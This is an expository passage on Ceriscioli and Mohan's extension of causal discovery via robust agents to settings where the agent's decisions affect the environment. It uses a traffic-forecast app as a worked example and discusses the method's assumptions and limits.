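Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, drop the assumption that decisions have no effect on the relevant environment. One of their examples is an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month but not whether it will rain. Its utility is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it uses water.

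We can read their abstract worked example as a traffic app that forecasts either "jam" or "clear" for a main road. Drivers may stay on the road or take a detour, depending on the forecast. The chance of a jam is 90% if they stay and 30% if they take the detour. The app's utility is 1 if its forecast is correct and 0 otherwise. We want to learn from the app's forecasts whether the drivers' route affects the chance of a jam.

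We tell the app that the police are sending everyone on the detour. The forecast can no longer influence the drivers, so we can look for a switching point as in the original proof. Suppose we apply this intervention with probability q and otherwise cause a jam directly. The app switches where 0.7q = 0.5, at q = 5/7, and we recover the 70% chance of a clear road. If we instead keep everyone on the main road and mix in an intervention that clears it, the switch comes at 5/9, and we recover the 90% chance of a jam. The chance of a jam differs between the two routes, so the drivers' route must affect jams. In larger graphs, the algorithm similarly fixes the variables outside the path it is examining.

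However, to use the algorithm, we must know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. For the app, we must already know how drivers respond to forecasts. We can then use the algorithm to work out what happens on the road as a result.

The traffic example shows why some such assumption is necessary. Compare drivers who always act on the forecast with drivers who ignore it and are equally likely to stay or take the detour:

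| | Drivers act on the forecast | Drivers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jam after the forecast "jam" | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a jam after the forecast "clear" | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that "jam" is correct | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that "clear" is correct | 10% | 40% |
| Advantage of forecasting "jam" | 20 points | 20 points |

The app should forecast "jam" for both types of driver, and by the same margin, because the margin depends only on the sum of the two chances of a jam, which is 120% for both. The margins stay equal under every local intervention on the route or the road, and under every mixture of these interventions. An app could therefore have zero regret under all these shifts, and we still couldn't tell from its choices whether drivers respond to its forecasts. The extension covers environments in which people react, but it doesn't show that a robust agent must know how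 they react to its decisions.

The other conditions of Theorem 1 still apply, including that the agent must be exactly optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on an extension to agents with some regret. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Another difficulty arises when people respond to the agent's whole policy, as an attacker does who studies a classifier before choosing an image. In a causal graph, a variable can depend on the decision the agent actually makes, but not on what the agent would have done with other inputs. Treating the choice of policy as the decision gets around this, and Richens and Everitt mention doing so for tasks with many steps. But the observer would then have to know in advance how people respond to every possible policy. A system with ten yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, even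 without counting those that choose at random.

For tasks that unfold over time, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the algorithm to two consecutive steps and assume that the same probabilities govern every step. In their example, irrigation makes a farm's soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, so two rainy days would suggest that irrigation never matters. People who gradually learn to game a system cause the same problem, unless the model's state includes what they have learned.

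When several agents share an environment, the method treats all but one of them as part of that environment, each with a fixed policy. A single robust agent's choices are then enough to recover the causal model, apart from the mechanisms the method assumes are known, and this model can be used to calculate good policies for the other agents. The policies must stay fixed because, if the other drivers' apps also adapt to each intervention, changing one mechanism changes others, and the shift no longer matches its description. Many causal discovery methods assume independent mechanisms, which Richens and Everitt note is equivalent to assuming that no agents are involved in producing the data. Once trained, the original Go attacker meets the fixed-policy condition because it plays the same way against everyone, but attackers that retrain after every new defence do not.
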